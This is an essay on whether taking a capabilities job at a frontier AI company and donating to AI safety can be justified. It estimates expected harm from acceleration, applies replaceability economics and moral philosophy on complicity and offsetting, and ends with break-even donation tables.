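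The percentage point is only a guess, and the people closest to the question disagree about it. In the essay that called for pacing, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive "could greatly reduce the risk". Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year would halve it should use 5 points, which gives about 18,000 expected deaths for the average employee. Lifland and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and that one or two more won't be enough. A reader who agrees might conclude that one extra year achieves little by itself and use a tenth of a point, which gives about 350.

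The calculation also assumes that somebody uses the extra time. If governments and safety researchers would only put off their work until the last moment, a later date gains nothing. Some months also matter more than others. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think that slowing down was pointless, and who still thinks a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an early language model, would have changed nothing. The commenter now thinks six extra months "might decide how this goes", because AI agents have sped up the best safety researchers so much. If that is right, each minute of acceleration does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2019. However, speeding up AI also gives safety researchers their AI tools sooner, which makes up for some of the lost time.

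An average speedup of 23 minutes can matter even though companies schedule releases by the day or week and most employees never move a release date. If an engineer has a 1 in 436 chance each year of bringing the crucial system forward by a week, the average effect is 23 minutes. Most engineers will turn out to have had no effect, but a few will have had a much larger one, and no one can tell beforehand who they will be.

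### One researcher in 6,000

An older argument for taking such jobs is that one more researcher makes little difference to a large field. If about 6,000 people publish at the main machine learning conferences, one more speeds up progress by 1/6,000. Over a year, that moves the field ahead by about 88 minutes, nearly four times the average employee's 23 minutes. At 1 percentage point per year, those 88 minutes come to about 13,000 expected deaths.

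The figure of 6,000 is a poor guide to the present. Conference authors include students with little computing power, whereas people at frontier AI companies work on the systems that might be dangerous. The argument also attributes all progress to researchers, although chips contribute too. Companies used to publish most of their methods, so one person's idea could help everyone at once, but now an idea may stay inside one company for months before rivals find it out or rediscover it.

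A more current headcount brings the two estimates closer together. LinkedIn counts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026 add up to about 26,000 people. If those three companies were responsible for all progress at the frontier, the average employee would account for 20 minutes of that progress a year. This is close to the other method's 23 minutes partly by luck, because the 90 days were a guess, but only the 23 depends on that guess. An average between a few minutes and an hour and a half seems reasonable.

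### Could acceleration be harmless, or even good?

According to the hardware overhang argument, chips that pile up during a slowdown make later progress faster. If that's right, researchers may quickly find the ideas the engineer doesn't find today once they have more chips to test them with. This would make up some of the 23 minutes, so the true figure would be lower.

Part of the reply is that revenue from AI pays for many of the chips, so someone who makes AI products more successful is adding to the overhang. A slowdown also doesn't have to leave chips idle. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. The company could switch the chips back as soon as the limit ended, so Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year gained to put something more durable in place. The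 overhang is therefore a real problem for a short, voluntary pause, but it is a weak reason to take a capabilities job, because turning the job down only slows progress slightly while everyone keeps using their chips.

Another argument is that the world is safer with a careful company at the front. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as the founding idea of Anthropic. It argues that if careful people refuse to build the technology, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian states build it first, so Anthropic tries to succeed commercially in a way that makes rivals compete on safety. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in 2023, committing itself to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's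 policy seems to have influenced theirs. If a company's safety practices do spread like this, an engineer who helps it stay at the front might reduce risk overall, even while speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to build superintelligence pushes its rivals to race too, and that the safety practices it spreads are still nowhere near good enough. A company can also set an example from second place. A lead makes the world safer only if the company eventually gives some of it up to be careful. Anthropic has begun to, but by Lifland's numbers its six-week delay to pretraining gave the world 2 or 3 extra days. A year's work by about 190 average employees would cancel out a 3-day delay. The argument better justifies a job that makes a company more careful than one that makes it faster, and even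 then it depends on whether that company deserves trust.

The last argument is that people also die while advanced AI is delayed. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, bringing it forward by 23 minutes would save about 2,600 lives, which is comparable to the 3,500 expected deaths from the extra risk. The two sides balance if an extra year of preparation lowers the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a year would achieve less than that, and who believes that AI will end death, should conclude that the engineer's work does more good than harm even without any donations.

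Few people expect AI to stop all deaths at once. Amodei, one of the more optimistic forecasters, thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If AI prevented a third of deaths at first, the balance would fall to 0.25 points. The comparison also counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, while a delay would only make them wait, so someone who gives future people much weight will want the extra time even if it removes far less risk. Some of the benefits also don't need faster frontier progress, because doctors and scientists are still learning to use the models they have.

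Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. But in September 2026 he concluded that AI companies must make their models more capable at a slower pace, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He is still hiring engineers to make models more capable.

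## Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

If the engineer turns down an offer from Anthropic, the company will probably hire somebody else. Even so, probably more than half of the harm from a capabilities job would not happen if the engineer declined it, because an extra engineer lets AI companies grow as well as displacing other people. People who defend earning to give in harmful jobs often argue that the work will go ahead whoever does it, so the engineer's only real effect is to move money to charity. That argument assumes that nearly all the harm would happen anyway.

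### MacAskill's argument

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013, in print 2014) gives the example of a graduate called Sophie who has two job offers. She could work as a doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year. Or she could earn $150,000 in a lucrative job, donate two-thirds and live on the same $50,000.

The paper gives much the same reasons for donating as MacAskill's case for banking, but adds figures. Sophie's donations would pay for two charity workers. They could also go to the best health programmes in poor countries, which do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If the best cause changed over a 30-year career, she could redirect her donations far more easily than she could switch from a career in poverty relief to one in green technology.

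The last reason is replaceability. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the runner-up would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job, whereas nearly all of her donations would be extra. MacAskill multiplies the reasons together. If Sophie's donations pay for two workers instead of one, at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her, then donating is 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times better.

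The argument extends to harmful jobs because the replacement would do the harm but would not donate. In MacAskill's example, Sophie is offered a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she turns it down, someone else will help produce the same carbon dioxide. If she accepts, emissions will be no higher, and may be lower because she cares about them, and her donations will help people. Nobody is worse off, so everyone affected should want her to accept. The argument seems to apply well to AI because extinction, like climate change, threatens everybody. If the replacement would do exactly the same capabilities work, an engineer's donations to safety lower the risk for everyone alive.

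At Anthropic the replacement might donate too, since about half the staff take part in the equity programme. The bigger problem is that the argument assumes the replacement would do the same harm. MacAskill says in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex", but sets the complications aside because they don't affect the philosophical point. They do greatly change the answer for an engineer with a real job offer.

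### The chain of moves

The person who would replace the engineer would leave another post empty. Somebody would have to fill that post, which would leave a third one empty, and so on. In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the Iteration Effect. Comparing a worker with only one replacement, which Todd calls the "Simple Analysis", goes wrong because it leaves out this effect. The thesis develops a "Sophisticated Analysis" that adds up the changes at every step.

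Suppose the engineer would speed up AI by 20 minutes a year, the runner-up by 18 and a third candidate by 16. If the engineer accepts Anthropic's offer, the runner-up joins OpenAI and the third candidate goes to a bank. If the engineer declines, the runner-up joins Anthropic and the third candidate joins OpenAI.

The Simple Analysis gives a difference of 20 − 18 = 2 minutes. Counting both companies gives (20 + 18) − (18 + 16) = 4 minutes. Longer chains of replacements make the difference larger, because it is the gap between the engineer and the weakest person the industry hires only because the engineer said no. If OpenAI would have left its post empty instead of hiring the third candidate, accepting the job adds the full 20 minutes. If the third candidate would have gone into safety research instead of banking, accepting the job keeps a researcher in safety work, which is a benefit.

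Nobody can trace a real chain like this, so economists instead ask how many jobs of that kind exist at the end of it.

### How many jobs does one more worker add?

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) applies the introductory supply and demand model to this question. When one more person is willing to do a type of work, pay falls very slightly, so companies create jobs and some other workers leave for different fields.

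Let d be the percentage by which companies increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and s the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls when pay falls by 1%. These are the sizes of the elasticities of demand and supply. Suppose N people work in the market and the newcomer's arrival lowers pay by x%. Companies create N × d × x/100 jobs, and N × s × x/100 other workers leave. Pay stops falling when the new jobs and the departures together make room for one person:

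N × d × x/100 + N × s × x/100 = 1

So N × x/100 = 1/(d + s), and

New jobs = d / (d + s)

If the elasticity of labor demand (d) is 1 and the elasticity of labor supply (s) is 0.5, one more willing worker adds 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds of a job, on average and displaces a third of another worker. This happens because the extra worker lowers pay, by about $37 a year in a market of 10,000 engineers earning $550,000 each.

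No company notices $37, and an extra applicant usually changes nothing. But if a company has been putting off a decision and is close to hiring one more person, an extra applicant can lead it to do so. If 1,000 new applicants would add 667 jobs, each adds two-thirds of a job on average.

The result depends heavily on the two elasticities. The values in this table are invented to show how much.

| Kind of market | d | s | New jobs per extra worker |
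|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places, such as medical training | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workers switch easily to other fields | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Measurements don't narrow this down much. According to 80,000 Hours, Sullivan estimated that s for nurses at a single hospital was between 1.3 and 3.8, and Staiger and colleagues later put it at 0.1. With d = 1, these estimates imply 0.2 to 0.9 of a new job. Todd gave a similar range, 0.2 to 0.8, in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

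For AI, it is better to treat the whole frontier industry as the market than a single company. Engineers can move from Anthropic to OpenAI without much loss, so s is high for either company alone, and an extra applicant to one of them may add few jobs there. But the people pushed towards a rival go on speeding up AI. Leaving the industry usually means a large pay cut, and many of the staff find the work fascinating or important, so few would leave if pay fell a little, and s is low for the industry as a whole. The industry also has only a few large employers, which makes the number of new jobs slightly higher than the formula predicts. Two-thirds of a job therefore seems a reasonable guess for what an extra researcher or engineer with rare skills adds. Recruiters and salespeople can do similar work in any industry, so s is higher for them and the figure is probably below a half.

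Jobs also aren't the same thing as work. If the engineer is better than the person they push out, some extra work gets done even when the number of jobs stays the same. Let q be the quality of the other person's work as a fraction of the engineer's. Then

Share that would not have happened anyway = 1 − q × s / (d + s)

With d = 1, s = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the share is 70%. If the number of jobs is fixed (d = 0), the share is 10%, as in the simple version. If the company can't find anyone else, it is close to 100%.

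### When companies hire everyone good enough

Some companies don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn, who had worked in software and finance, points out that Jane Street takes on as many qualified people as it can find. It turns nobody away because a new trader has joined, so without that trader it would simply be smaller. Kuhn concludes that nobody should use replaceability as a general answer to the objection that the ends don't justify the means. (Kuhn doesn't think that Jane Street does anything unethical, so this isn't a complaint about the firm.)

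Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote about replaceability early on, agreed in a comment that many uses of the idea make people's reasoning worse. But he doubted that a hiring bar means nobody gets pushed out, because companies have reasons for where they set the bar. As more people enter finance, each trade becomes less profitable, and firms slowly raise the standard for the next hire. Companies with a hiring bar may therefore behave much as the supply and demand model predicts, even if managers never think about elasticities.

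The same thing probably happens with experiments at AI companies, which can be choosier about what they run when more researchers share the chips. But the estimate of 18 minutes for one extra engineer already accounts for shared chips, so subtracting more for them would be a mistake.

### 80,000 Hours retreats

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the simple version. Its early post *The replaceability effect* used banking as an example to ask whether someone could take a harmful job and do more good with the pay. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd said that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that the direct effect of a harmful career was zero. But 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) admits that the organisation had occasionally suggested that direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful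 jobs. 80,000 Hours apologised, mainly because the idea may have put people off useful jobs by persuading them that someone else would do just as well.

The 2015 article gives three reasons for the change. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one. And the person who would otherwise have had the job does something else, with effects that are hard to trace. Being replaceable makes someone's true effect smaller than it looks, but it's unclear by how much, and a large harm could still be large after being halved. 80,000 Hours still thinks that donations are harder to replace than work, because so few people give away 30% or more of their income, but it now calls this a relatively weak argument for earning to give.

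80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning in its guide to frontier AI companies. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so another skilled worker would increase the amount of work done.

This part of the guide dates from 2024, and the evidence since then is mixed. Companies that offer mid-level staff about $550,000 a year presumably can't get equally good people for much less. But high pay doesn't prove that the jobs would otherwise go unfilled, and Forethought's interviews suggest that slow experiments hold these companies back more than a shortage of staff does. A company that fails to hire an engineer can also spend the cash part of the pay on chips, which offsets some of the loss. But much of the pay is equity, which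 doesn't come out of the computing budget.

One more ordinary engineer adds 18 minutes each year, and a 70% share of that is about 13 minutes. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, those 13 minutes amount to about 2,000 expected deaths. A 20% share, the bottom of Todd's range, amounts to about 550. Replaceability therefore changes the harm by a factor of about four across that range, while reasonable guesses about the value of an extra year differ by a factor of 50. Engineers who are unsure whether the job does more harm than good will rarely find the answer by working out who else would take it.

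### When the replacement is an AI

If the engineer declines, the team could also run more AI agents. Agents are already a realistic substitute on well-defined coding tasks, so an engineer who did only those tasks would be almost fully replaceable.

But as METR found, agents can't yet handle the most important parts of model training alone. Researchers still have to choose the experiments and notice when the results are wrong, and agents make the differences between those researchers matter more. If Cotra is right that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, a researcher who is 10% better than the runner-up adds as much extra labour as one researcher without AI. For now, agents probably make good researchers harder to replace, though they make routine programmers easier to replace.

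The effect of turning down a job could change within the four years an equity grant takes to vest. Once AI agents can direct themselves, an engineer's refusal will barely slow AI development. An engineer who took the job to donate would then speed up AI very little, but the company would also have less reason to keep paying them.

### Would a less careful person take over?

Some people who fear AI defend staying at a frontier company by arguing that someone less worried would replace them. This is plausible. Companies hire mainly for skill, so the runner-up is probably almost as good at the work but may care much less about the risks.

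The 1,386 signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter would make up about 5% of the roughly 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind if they all worked there. Suppose they were all researchers and all resigned. Hiring 10% more researchers raises total progress by about 3%, so losing 5% would lower it by about 1.5%, or about 1% after the companies had replaced some of them. That would delay AI by three or four days for each year they stayed away, slightly more than the forecast effect of Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. But the companies would also lose most of the employees who had publicly asked for a slowdown. If pressure from staff has any real influence on safety decisions, the delay doesn't seem worth that loss.

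The comparison leaves out what people do after they leave. They can advise governments, do safety research elsewhere or criticise their former employer in public. Some safety-focused staff resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024, and that May a public outcry made the company stop using financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. The outcry probably wouldn't have happened if nobody had left.

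The argument gives an engineer little reason to accept a capabilities job. Someone who decides when a model is safe to release can do a lot of good by being more careful than whoever would otherwise have the job, but an engineer who makes training runs more efficient has few chances to be careful and does more harm the better they are at the work.

### The weapons scientist

Apart from how much harm the engineer adds, there is the moral question of whether people may do harm that would have happened anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else would do it otherwise. If this is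 a good excuse, it's hard to think of a wrong act that it couldn't excuse. Even a hired killer could use it, because someone else can always be found to do the job. But the excuse is also hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts only by their consequences.

Glover begins with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes only one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches still disappear. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't dismiss 13 minutes of acceleration just because nobody would notice them. The example doesn't answer the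 weapons scientist's argument that someone else would take the job, because a bandit who stays at home saves 100 beans only if no other bandit takes his place.

Glover answers the scientist by pointing to side effects. Someone who turns down weapons work can look for useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its social value. Refusing on principle also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in order to do it badly is a poor alternative, because the scientist would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of life. An engineer who tried this at an AI company would also struggle to earn the money, since bonuses and further equity usually go to people who do the job well.

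Refusals can also encourage more refusals. Glover calls such effects spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying makes others less willing to buy. If turning down capabilities work became normal, the early refusals would have achieved much more than removing a few workers. But nobody knows where a spiral starts, and one unknown engineer's refusal may influence no one.

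Glover accepts that side effects won't always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and little hope of other work might be right to take it. Few people with an offer from a frontier AI company are in that position.

### Harm that was coming anyway

Many people think the scientist should refuse even if all the side effects favour accepting. Glover names this view after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person lets lies come into the world, but not through his own actions. 80,000 Hours made a similar point in 2015, arguing that it's wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. On this view, the engineer is responsible for the harm done by the work, even if a replacement would have been willing to do it.

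Glover rejects the principle because following it may harm others. In his view, refusing a job when that would make the outcome worse puts too much weight on one's own purity. He thinks people find the principle attractive because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire the honesty or the horror of killing that leads someone to refuse, and still think refusing was a mistake.

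The opposite worry is that the replaceability argument could justify any job, however harmful. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that it would justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb if someone equally qualified was willing to do it instead. MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because they would damage the reputation of earning to give. But reputation is a poor test of which careers to exclude, since drug dealers are popular in some places and bankers are unpopular in many.

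The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a better test in a comment on the same page. Contract killers violate people's rights directly, so it makes no difference whether someone else would do the killing. Bankers who obey the law may contribute to harm indirectly, through a larger system, and in their case it can matter whether someone else would take the job. The post's writer replied that if ten hitmen each give a victim a dose of poison too small to kill, but the ten doses together are fatal, all ten have done something terrible.

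Capabilities engineers fall somewhere between the bankers and the poisoners. Like the bankers, they work legally and don't intend to hurt anyone. But if they believe the system they are building could kill everyone, they foresee the harm as clearly as a poisoner who hopes the other nine will lose their nerve.

On the figures above, Glover and his opponents would both count about 13 of the engineer's 18 minutes against the job, because those minutes would not have happened otherwise. They disagree only about the other 5, which someone else would have supplied.

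## Can donations make up for harm done at work?

An ordinary capabilities engineer may bring dangerous AI about 13 minutes closer each year, even after allowing for the people who would have done the work anyway. An engineer who gives to AI safety to make up for this is attempting what philosophers call moral offsetting, which means doing a harmful thing and paying to prevent an equal or greater harm. A gift to AI safety is a better offset than most because it protects the same people the job endangers. The size of the gift is much harder to settle, since reasonable assumptions give answers from less than a tenth of the engineer's pay to more than all of it.

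### Three ways to make up for a harm

Some offsets remove the danger before anyone is harmed. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, describe a town whose motor boats leak a toxin into a river and endanger people downstream. Meg takes her boat out but also runs a machine that removes as much toxin as the boat releases, so nobody downstream is in more danger than if she had stayed at home. People who pay for trees to absorb the carbon from a flight are trying to do the same thing.

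*Demand offsetting* (Christiano, 2021) describes a strict form of offsetting for eggs. A farmer who treats hens well sells the eggs on the ordinary wholesale market and separately sells a certificate for each egg. Someone who eats a factory-farmed egg and buys a certificate adds one egg to demand and one humane egg to supply, so factory farms produce no more eggs than before. But Christiano guesses that offsetting all the harm of factory farming this way would cost $300 billion a year, making it at least ten times less cost-effective than the campaigns that animal welfare donors usually fund.

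Other offsets prevent a similar harm to somebody else. Greg goes boating on Meg's river but runs his machine in a different one, which makes people there safer. It's hard to see how that justifies the danger to people on Meg's river. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* gives the example of Jeff, who eats meat and donates an extra $200 a year to animal charities. He has worked out that the money prevents as much harm as his diet causes, but it doesn't help the animals he eats.

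Some people try to make up for harm by donating to an unrelated cause. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine that Hiroki breaks Gemma's foot with a brick and then donates to UNICEF. Few people would think that he had made things right. Paying Gemma's hospital bills would at least compensate her, though it wouldn't undo the injury. Someone who helped cause human extinction couldn't even do that, because nobody would be left to compensate.

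### Is a gift to AI safety like Meg's machine?

When a catastrophe threatens everybody, a gift that reduces the risk protects the same people the job endangers. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, the 13 minutes of preparation lost to the engineer's work raise it by about 1 in 4 million. A gift that lowers it by the same amount leaves everyone alive facing the same risk as if the engineer had neither taken the job nor made the gift. So a large enough gift puts the engineer in Meg's position, not Greg's or Jeff's.

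Gifts to AI safety also avoid an objection to carbon offsets. Weather is chaotic, so releasing carbon over the Atlantic and absorbing it in the Congo changes which storms occur decades later and whom they kill. John and colleagues conclude that most carbon offsets help some people and harm others. Barry and Cullity reply that offsetting doesn't worsen anyone's chances, just as shaking the bag before a lottery draw may change who loses but makes nobody likelier to lose. This dispute hardly arises with extinction, because either everyone dies or nobody does.

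John and colleagues have another case that is harder to answer. A mercenary fires into a crowd, then regrets it and throws in a bulletproof vest for someone to pick up before the bullets land. Even if this returns each civilian's risk to what it was before the shooting, the shooting still seems wrong. An engineer isn't trying to hurt anyone, which is a big difference, but the case suggests that restoring everyone's chances isn't always enough. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, reaches a similar conclusion about emissions, denying both that offsetting gives the same net result as not emitting and that only the net result matters.

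The comparison with Meg is also weaker in practice than in principle, because she can measure the toxin, whereas the engineer can only guess at the size of the harm and of the benefit. Barry and Cullity judge risks by the evidence that a person can reasonably be expected to know, so a lucky outcome does not excuse a careless guess. And if the company's models put people out of work or help criminals defraud them, a gift to prevent extinction does nothing for those victims.

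The timing of a donation also matters. Barry and Cullity cite an estimate that one person's lifetime of emissions takes about six months of life in total from other people. Because carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, offsets that take effect a year late leave about a thousandth of the harm, or four hours of life. Donors trying to offset harm from AI may have much less time. If dangerous systems arrive in three years and the gift spends two of them in locked shares and a donor-advised fund, it has only one year left to help. Cash given now is therefore a better offset than the same amount of equity given later.

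### Which gifts count

Barry and Cullity (2021) looked for rules about when a good action can excuse a risky one. If people downstream have paid someone to take 100 units of toxin out of a river, that person can't use the removal to excuse a boat trip that pollutes it, because the removal was already owed. By this rule, an engineer who promised years ago to give away 10% of any income can't count that 10% as an offset.

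Barry and Cullity also deny credit for paying other people to behave better. If Meg paid her neighbour Ned to cancel his boat trip and then went boating herself, the river would be as dirty as if Ned had gone. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, thinks this rule is too strict. Suppose Meg has $100, enough to remove all 100 units of pollution that her boat releases. Ned will stay at home for $50, which leaves her $50 to remove 50 units. The second plan leaves the river cleaner for the same money, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it. Berkey would instead require people to spend at least what it would cost to remove their own pollution, in whatever way cuts the danger most.

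If an engineer gives to a group that campaigns to slow AI development, most of the gift's effect comes from stopping other people's work, so on Barry and Cullity's view it wouldn't excuse the engineer's own work. On Berkey's view it could, as long as the engineer didn't choose that gift just because it was cheap.

Foerster would not call the engineer's plan offsetting. On his definition, the good deed must be possible without the bad one, as it is for Jeff, who could stop eating meat and still donate the $200. The engineer could give $20,000 from an ordinary salary, but probably couldn't give $275,000 without a job like this one. John and colleagues describe such cases as choosing the lesser evil. In one way this is a stronger defence, because it avoids the usual complaint that offsetters could do the good without the harm. But it fails if a less harmful job would pay enough to fund the same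 gift, and some trading firms pay very well.

Foerster also separates whether a gift can make a harmful act permissible from whether it can make up for the blame. On several moral theories, a gift can't make the act permissible. Kantian ethics, for example, forbids treating a person merely as a means, however well one treats somebody else. Foerster thinks donors can still make up for the blame if they care at least partly about the people they help, not only about their own moral record. The less they care, the more they have to do. Jeff could probably make up for eating meat by giving a kidney to a stranger, even if he did it mostly to clear his conscience.

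### Can any payment offset extinction?

Many people who accept carbon offsets reject offsets for murder. In the Slate Star Codex post *Ethics Offsets*, Scott Alexander assumes that giving $3,340 to global health saves about one life on average. He imagines a millionaire who gives 100 times that, $334,000, to be sure of saving a life, and then kills a man he dislikes. The millionaire also pays for the side effects, with gifts to the police for the wasted time and to the city for the fear. Alexander still can't say exactly why the murder is wrong.

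Two years later, in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he proposed that people can pay to make up for leaving the world a worse place, but not for breaking a moral rule that a community depends on. If the owner of a power plant emits a million tons of carbon and pays to prevent 1.1 million elsewhere, hardly anyone would object. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less harm, but a donation to prevent other people from spitting doesn't excuse it.

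Capabilities work breaks no rule that most people recognise, so by this test an engineer may offset it. But some people who fear AI are trying to create such a rule and make the work as shameful as building biological weapons. Alexander admits that people who eat meat and donate to offset it may get in the way of campaigners who want meat-eating to be shocking. Similarly, an engineer who takes the job and donates, however generously, makes the job look more respectable.

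In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about pledges for AI company staff, one participant objected that nobody can offset "creating a world ender". The usual reply is that no single engineer creates one. People also accept small risks to others for convenience. Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving costs American pedestrians under 20 about 80 hours of life in total. But if a year of work adds a 1 in 4 million risk of killing 8 billion people, that amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. This is far more harm than driving does, and only an equally large reduction in risk could make up for it.

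John and colleagues also give a general argument against offsets that help people other than those harmed. If a gift can excuse a small wrong, a slightly larger gift should excuse a slightly worse one. Repeated enough times, this step implies that some gift could excuse burning down a house with a family of six inside. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say where the line falls and why. The argument doesn't directly apply to a gift that protects the same people the job endangers, but it does apply if the engineer's money goes to malaria nets, or if the job harms people in ways the gift can't protect against.

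### The price of a chatbot subscription

If offsetting is possible in principle, the next problem is the price. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum estimated it in 2025 for a smaller harm, paying for a chatbot. The customer's money helps an AI company grow, which makes dangerous AI arrive very slightly sooner, and the customer could cancel this out by giving to AI safety. The calculation has four inputs:

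- How much $1 of revenue adds to the company's value. The middle estimate is $7, as for a typical startup, but Anthropic's latest funding round at the time valued it at 36 times revenue.
- How much of the added value the company raises from investors and spends, which is put at 5% to 20%.
- How much all frontier AI companies spend in a year, which is put at $66 billion for 2026. (The assumptions given actually imply about $84 billion.)
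- How much money it would take to cancel all the harm that the companies do. The estimate is 10 to 100 times what AI safety groups spend, which it puts at $30 million to $100 million a year. That gives $300 million to $10 billion.

Then

Donation per $1 = value added × share raised and spent × cost of cancelling all the harm ÷ total company spending

With middle values, the estimate is 7 × 0.1 × $1.7 billion ÷ $66 billion, or about 2 cents. The published model, which uses a range of values for each input, has a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. The model's creator decided to give $1 for every $1 spent on the chatbot.

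The mean is 14.5 times the median because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers. Usually at least one of them is low, which keeps the result small, but occasionally they are all high and the result is very large. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products like this usually do, only about one in eight is above 87 cents, but those results account for nearly nine-tenths of the mean.

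The mean required donation is probably too high for a donor who only wants the expected effect to be zero. Suppose that $1 of subscription does 10 units of harm, and $1 of safety work is equally likely to do 10 or 100 units of good. The donor would have to give $1 in the first case and 10 cents in the second, an average of 55 cents. But $1 of safety work does 55 units of good on average, so about 18 cents is enough to balance the expected harm. Averaging the required donations gives too much weight to the cases where safety work achieves little.

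The 2026 figures change the inputs by very different amounts. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is 5.4% of the valuation, near the bottom of the 5–20% range. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page of rough estimates, puts investment in AI capabilities at more than $100 billion a year. Counts of all AI investment exceed $600 billion. Manifund expects $1.85 billion in safety grants in 2026, far above the $100 million at the top of the model's range, though Manifund counts more kinds of work. The table keeps the first two inputs at $7 and 10%.

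| Total company spending | Cost of cancelling all the harm | Donation per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (original) | $1.7 billion (original) | 1.8 cents |
| $100 billion | $1.7 billion | 1.2 cents |
| $600 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.2 cents |
| $100 billion | $18.5 billion (10 times 2026 grants) | 13 cents |
| $100 billion | $185 billion (100 times 2026 grants) | $1.30 |

The cost of cancelling all the harm matters most, and nobody knows it. The original middle value of $1.7 billion is slightly less than the safety grants expected in 2026. If that value were right, the safety field would already have enough money to cancel all the harm AI companies do, which almost nobody in the field believes. But there is also no good reason to expect the true cost to be a fixed multiple of what donors gave last year.

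### From a subscription to a salary

An employee speeds up AI mainly by working on it, not by adding to revenue, so the first two inputs drop out. The adapted formula is

Break-even share of pay = share that would not have happened anyway × harm of $1 of pay relative to $1 of average spending × cost of cancelling all the harm ÷ total company spending

At $550,000 each, the 26,000 or so people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would cost about $14 billion a year, or about a seventh of the $100 billion in total spending. If Tadepalli and Cotra are roughly right about where progress comes from, researchers' labour accounts for between a quarter and a third of it, so $1 of pay does about twice as much harm as $1 of average spending. If 70% of the harm would not happen otherwise, an employee would have to donate 2% of their pay to break even if the total cost is $1.7 billion, 26% if it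 is $18.5 billion and 260% if it is $185 billion. These percentages don't depend on salary, because better-paid employees presumably do more harm and can also give more.

It is more useful to measure the job's harm in lost preparation time. Both the job and the gift change the chance of extinction, so they can be compared by estimating how much money, given to AI safety, would do as much good as one extra year of preparation. For a job that takes away 13 minutes of preparation, the break-even gift is about 1/40,000 of that sum. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous AI is, because a higher risk increases the job's harm and the gift's benefit in the same proportion.

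| Gift worth as much as an extra year | Break-even gift per year | Share of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | $46,000 | 8% |
| $10 billion | $247,000 | 45% |
| $22 billion | $544,000 | 99% |

The top row is close to a minimum for anyone who thinks acceleration is harmful, so 8% is probably too low. An extra year would let existing donors pay for another year of safety work, currently about $1.85 billion a year. It would also give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to study systems that aren't yet dangerous, and money can't easily buy that time.

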